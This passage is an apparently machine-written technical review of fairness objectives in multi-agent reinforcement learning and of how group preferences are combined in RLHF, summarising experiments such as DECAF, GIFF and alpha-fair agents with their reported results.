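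Tracking each driver's accumulated return greatly increases the number of states. With five drivers whose returns are whole numbers from 0 to 20, there are about four million possible lists of accumulated returns for every original state. Nash welfare adds another difficulty, because the agent gets no reward for any trip until every driver has had at least one.

Even an agent that knows exactly what its actions do may be unable to find the best policy in a reasonable time. Fan and colleagues proved this for expected Nash welfare using a problem in which indivisible items arrive one at a time and the agent decides who gets each. The best policy divides the items to maximize Nash welfare, and even approximating that division beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard. Maximizing the welfare of expected returns avoids this problem because a lottery can in effect split an item.

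Fan and colleagues' algorithm estimates a list of future returns for each action, adds the rewards accumulated so far, and chooses the action with the highest welfare. In two simulated environments, it did better than both the best weighted sum and a version that chose actions without using past rewards.

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) uses memory for a similar reason. In one of its examples, two players want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. Each round, whoever leads gets 2 and the other gets 1. If the same player leads for ten rounds, the totals are 20 and 10, but if they take turns, each gets 15. The mediator learns to choose the leader to raise the lower return, and its state includes what each player has received so far.

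### Otters, traffic lights and a data centre

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues compared standard agents with agents trained on Gini welfare in three simulations. In the first, an agent spends ten simulated years managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, and each species' population density counts as one return. In the second, the agent controls the traffic lights where four roads meet, and each road's return is the negative of its waiting time. In the third, it divides bandwidth among 16 computers. They trained each agent 50 times in the first two simulations and 20 times in the third.

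The agents trained on Gini welfare scored higher on it in all three simulations, with less relative spread between the returns. In the otter and abalone simulation, the lower of the two densities rose, but the average density fell. In the traffic light simulation, average waits were longer. Gini welfare was a practical choice for the traffic lights because it can handle negative returns.

The weights halved with each rank up from the worst-off. With two species, this mildly favors the worse-off one, which gets twice the weight of the other, but with 16 computers the worst-off one gets 32,768 times the weight of the best-off one. The third experiment is therefore close to a test of maximin and gives little evidence about how milder Gini weights would work in a large group.

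A later experiment shows that an agent can also fail to learn what its objective rewards. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* trained agents to gather several crops that regrow, and treated each crop's harvest as a return. The table gives averages over five runs for three standard learning algorithms.

| Algorithm and objective | Total harvest | Smallest crop | Largest crop |
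|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, total return | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO, Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| A2C, total return | 600 | 0.01 | 600 |
| A2C, Gini welfare | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |
| DQN, total return | 530 | 0.09 | 506 |
| DQN, Gini welfare | 619 | 0.05 | 559 |

When trained on the welfare function, only PPO learned to spread its harvest across crops, and its total fell by 31 per cent. A2C kept gathering almost only one crop. The paper's own method leaves a trained policy unchanged and adjusts its action probabilities using a separate estimate of future welfare. Applied to PPO, this method raised the total to 804, but the smallest crop reached only 0.03.

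### Two training studies from 2026

In their 2026 paper, Siddique and colleagues trained a single network to produce a policy for each set of preference weights a user might choose. They compared a basic version with one that tracks accumulated rewards and another that also randomizes. They tested these on the otter and abalone problem, on a grid where an agent collects gold, gems and stones, and on an online shop that decides which of seven products to advertise.

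The new methods had the highest Gini scores in all three tests. In the grid, two baseline methods had little relative spread but also low welfare, so judging fairness by spread alone would have favored agents that collected very little of every resource. The new version with memory and randomization had more spread than the other new versions, but it also had the highest welfare.

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which every agent has its own policy. An action's advantage for an agent is how much better the action is for that agent than what the group would usually do. The method divides each agent's advantage by (ν + Vᵢ)^α, where Vᵢ is the agent's expected return and ν is a small positive constant, and adds the results. This applies the marginal weights of alpha-fairness to the learning signal. The agents update one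 after another, and a limit on each update keeps the policies from changing too much at once.

For an idealized version of the algorithm, Xu and colleagues prove that the alpha-fair objective never falls from one round to the next. Any policies the algorithm settles on form a Nash equilibrium, which here means that no agent can raise the shared objective by changing its own policy alone. An individual agent's return can still fall during training. The group can also get stuck when improving the objective requires two agents to change their policies together, for example when one has to leave a job before another can take it.

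The experiments used α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in two simulations. In the first, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough unpicked. In the second, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. The alpha-fair agents in the first simulation gathered slightly more apples than agents trained to maximize the total, and shared them more equally. Restraint helps everybody there, so fairness and efficiency needn't conflict. In the second simulation, the gain in apples was minimal, and an earlier method based on α = 1 seemed to do better.

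A higher α generally led to more equal results, but training became unstable when α exceeded 1. With α = 1.5, an agent with a hundredth of another's return gets a thousand times the other's weight (ignoring ν). If the worst-off agent then fails to explore, its unreliable signal dominates every agent's training. Smaller updates only partly solved the problem.

### What variance training gets right

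Kumar and Yeoh's DECAF system provides some of the best evidence for inequality penalties. One test has four agents, a single job and 100 steps. The agent holding the job earns 1 per step, and no other agent can take it until the holder leaves. Agents trained with a variance penalty learned to share the job well, as the table shows. Two earlier methods are SOTO, which can train on alpha-fairness or Gini welfare, and FEN, which uses the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

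| Training method | Total | Lowest return | Variance | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECAF, variance penalty with separate estimators | 95.8 | 22.2 | 2.5 | 43.4 |
| SOTO, alpha-fairness | 94.4 | 3.5 | 923 | 19.5 |
| SOTO, Gini welfare | 90.9 | 10.6 | 422 | 29.6 |
| FEN, coefficient of variation | 99.9 | 0 | 1,840 | 12.6 |

The agents trained on variance even had higher Gini welfare than the agents trained to maximize Gini welfare. But the methods differ in more than their objectives. DECAF's central controller finds the best joint assignment, whereas Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt SOTO and FEN to a setting where agents compete for a limited resource. FEN also trains on a measure of inequality, yet one of its agents kept the job almost the whole time.

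Kumar and Yeoh also trained DECAF on alpha-fairness with α = 1, Gini welfare and the lowest return. These versions generally offered a good range of trade-offs, but some did worse in the two tests that involve sharing a job. For alpha-fairness and Gini welfare, each agent received an equal share of any change in welfare. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that dividing the credit more informatively might help.

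They call maximin "a hard objective to learn" because the score changes only when the worst-off agent gains. If all four agents have nothing, no single agent can raise the minimum by earning something. So they gave extra credit to agents at the minimum that improved.

Variance has its own problem at the start of an episode, when no agent has earned anything. The first agent to earn 1 raises the variance from 0 to 0.19, so a large enough penalty outweighs the gain from the first useful action. Kumar and Yeoh report that agents then learn to avoid beneficial actions. To prevent this, they start each episode with small random balances, around 3 per agent in the job test, and let these fade over time. This gets the agents working, but a large penalty can still give the leader a negative weight later.

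The same weakness can affect how researchers choose between trained agents. Kumar and Yeoh chose which settings to report using a score of 0.1 times the total minus 0.9 times the variance. In a version of the job test where agents first have to walk to the job, one SOTO team earned nothing, so its total and variance were both 0 and it would score 0. A DECAF team with a total of 88.6 and a variance of 13.4 would score −3.2 and rank below the SOTO team, even though its lowest return was 18.1. Kumar and Yeoh applied the criterion only to their own methods.

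### One job, four agents

In October 2025, Kumar and Yeoh used the job test again for GIFF, which changes agents' decisions without retraining the agents. GIFF adjusts the values that agents have learned for their own benefit to make them fairer whenever a controller assigns actions. The result seems to count against Pareto-monotone welfare functions, because the agent holding the job never gives it up under the basic version of GIFF.

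Handing the job to another agent takes one step, during which nobody earns. If one agent keeps the job throughout, total earnings are 100. If the agents swap at every opportunity, nobody earns anything in half the steps and the total is 50. The best fair schedule lets each agent work for 24 steps in a row, for a total of 96.

| Schedule | Returns | Total | Product | Gini welfare, weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 |
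|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent keeps the job | (100, 0, 0, 0) | 100 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Constant turn-taking | 12.5 each on average | 50 | 24,414 | 23.4 |
| Long turns | (24, 24, 24, 24) | 96 | 331,776 | 45 |

(Three handovers cost only three steps, so by the rules as stated (25, 24, 24, 24) also looks possible. Strong Pareto would rank it above 24 each.)

Both welfare functions are clearly higher when turns are long. But GIFF scores each action by its local gain, which is the change in welfare if only the acting agent's return changes. Both functions give everybody a positive weight, so staying in the job always has a positive local gain. Leaving has a local gain of zero, so the agent stays, even if the controller uses only fairness and ignores the total.

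A variance penalty can avoid this trap because it can make staying in the job score worse than leaving. With a weight of 0.8 on the total and 0.2 on minus the variance, an agent that has held the job for 11 steps while the others have nothing improves the score by leaving, even if nobody takes its place. A penalty strong enough to reward a pure loss can therefore get the group through a step in which nobody holds the job, after which another agent can start work. This is the best practical argument for a penalty that violates strong Pareto, and the DECAF results suggest that such a penalty can work.

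The difficulty comes from how GIFF assigns credit, not from the welfare functions. Suppose two agents have three steps left, and the holder has 10 while the other has 1. If the holder stays, they end with (13, 1), and Nash welfare, the product of the two, is 13. If the holder leaves, one step is empty and the other agent works for two, so they end with (10, 3) and Nash welfare is 30. The local rule counts only the holder's next unit of income, so it misses the other agent's later gain. An agent could learn to leave if it received every change in welfare as its reward and had the accumulated returns in its state.

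Kumar and Yeoh solve the problem with a correction term. For each action, GIFF calculates how much welfare would rise on average if another agent received the same benefit, and subtracts this from the acting agent's own fairness gain. It multiplies the difference by how much the agent prefers the action to its worst alternative and by a setting δ. In the example with two agents, one more unit raises the logarithmic welfare by 0.095 if the holder gets it and by 0.693 if the other does, a difference of −0.598. Counting only the next step, and giving all the weight to fairness, the value of staying is 0.095 − 0.598δ. The holder therefore leaves if δ is more than about 0.16.

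In the full test, alpha-fairness came close to the best fair schedule with δ at about 0.1, while for Gini welfare the correction began to make a noticeable difference at about 0.3. When both δ and the weight on fairness were high, the Gini version switched to constant turn-taking, which earns every agent about half of what it would get with long turns. The correction term can therefore make every agent worse off, even though the underlying welfare function is Pareto-monotone. A designer who uses it has to check outcomes over the whole episode, as Kumar and Yeoh did when they searched for good settings.

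They also prove that, if no action lowers anyone's return, the sum of the local gains never exceeds the true gain in welfare from a joint assignment. For alpha-fairness the two are equal. This doesn't help with the handover, because the benefit of leaving the job comes only in later steps.

### Language models and groups that disagree

People often disagree about what makes a good answer from a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns from a reward that predicts which answers people prefer. If there are several groups of people, an answer can have a separate predicted reward for each group, and the trainer has to combine them.

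*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) provides the most informative comparison. In a federated system, each group keeps its own preference data. The study combined the groups' rewards by taking the minimum, average or maximum, or by using a rule called alpha aggregation. It measured how well the model's rankings agreed with those of the worst-served group, and scored equality between groups on a fairness index that reaches 1 at perfect equality.

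Alpha aggregation differs from alpha-fairness. According to *APPA* (2026), which builds on the same aggregation rule, it approaches the lowest reward as α falls towards minus infinity and the highest as α rises towards infinity. Adding a constant to every group's reward doesn't change the rule's rankings, so it suits rewards without a natural zero. The rule can't satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle for every α, although *APPA* lists the principle among its guarantees, because a rule close to the maximum favours the better off.

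With a reward based on Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, alpha aggregation gave a worst-group score of about 0.47 and a fairness index of about 0.92 on that measure. On a simpler yes-or-no measure, the figures were 0.31 and 0.97. Training on the minimum, which is meant to protect the worst-served group, made the groups more equal on the yes-or-no measure, raising the index to 0.99, but lowered the worst group's score to 0.28. As with GroupDRO, the training is a more likely cause than the objective. The reward and the yes-or-no score also measure agreement differently, so raising the minimum of one needn't raise the minimum of the other.

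*APPA* replaces the single α with weights that adapt to each group during training. It reports better trade-offs than using a fixed α or focusing only on the minimum. But guarantees for a fixed α don't automatically apply to changing weights, so a designer would need to check that a group's gain never lowers the overall score by changing the weights.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest group reward, does much worse when some groups contribute far less data than others. If the trainer has a poor estimate of what a group wants, giving that group more weight may just amplify the errors. The paper's method improves the estimates by using traits that groups share, and it did better in almost all of the experiments.

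*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses welfare priorities at an earlier stage, to decide whose preferences to collect. It collects human labels where the system's predictions are poor or where the designer has assigned more importance, and uses AI-generated labels for the rest. The training loss then counts every label equally. A designer can thus favour a poorly served group by learning more about it, without changing its weight in the final objective.

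*Projection Optimization* (2025) gives each group a target set of rewards and uses one of the functions Cousins proposed for losses to combine the groups' distances from their targets. Once a group reaches its target, its distance is zero and further gains don't count, so this objective is at most weakly Pareto-monotone.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses similar mathematics for a purpose unrelated to fairness between groups of people. It transforms separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness before combining them, which can stop a high score for one quality from hiding a low score for another.

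### Which studies could detect levelling down

If a fair agent levels down people's expected returns compared with an ordinary agent, it lowers the total, cannot raise the lowest expected return, and lowers the score of any Pareto-monotone welfare function of the expected returns. A rise in any of these measures therefore rules out levelling down, even if a study doesn't report individual returns. A fall in variance or in the Gini coefficient doesn't rule it out, because levelling down often lowers both.

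Researchers have to average each person's return before taking the minimum, because the reverse order can favor a policy that lowers everyone's expected return. For example, replacing a coin toss between returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a certain (0.4, 0.4) raises the average minimum from 0 to 0.4, but lowers each person's expected return from 0.5 to 0.4.

| Study | What it compares | Could it detect levelling down? |
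|---|---|---|
| Siddique and colleagues, 2020, otters and abalone | Each species' density | Yes |
| Siddique and colleagues, 2020, traffic and data centre | Gini score, spread, lowest and highest return | The higher Gini score rules it out, but the losers remain unknown |
| Xu and colleagues | Total apples and Gini index | A higher total rules it out |
| Kumar and Yeoh, DECAF | Total, lowest return, variance and welfare | Often, though it depends on the baseline |
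| Kumar and Yeoh, GIFF, homelessness | Total risk and Gini coefficient | No, if the total risk rises |
| *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* | Worst group's score and fairness index | Only a rise in the worst group's score rules it out |

The measures used in the homelessness experiment can show a gain in fairness even when no group is better off. GIFF assigned households to one of four kinds of help, using real data on their predicted risk of becoming homeless again. Kumar and Yeoh divided the households into groups in 38 different ways, by features such as race, gender and family size, and measured how far GIFF reduced the Gini coefficient of the groups' average risks for a given rise in total risk. Suppose two groups of equal size have risks of 29 and 32 per cent. Raising the first group's risk to 32 per cent would help nobody,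 but it would remove all the inequality between the groups while increasing total risk by less than 5 per cent. Comparing each group's risk before and after would show whether anything like this happened in the experiment.
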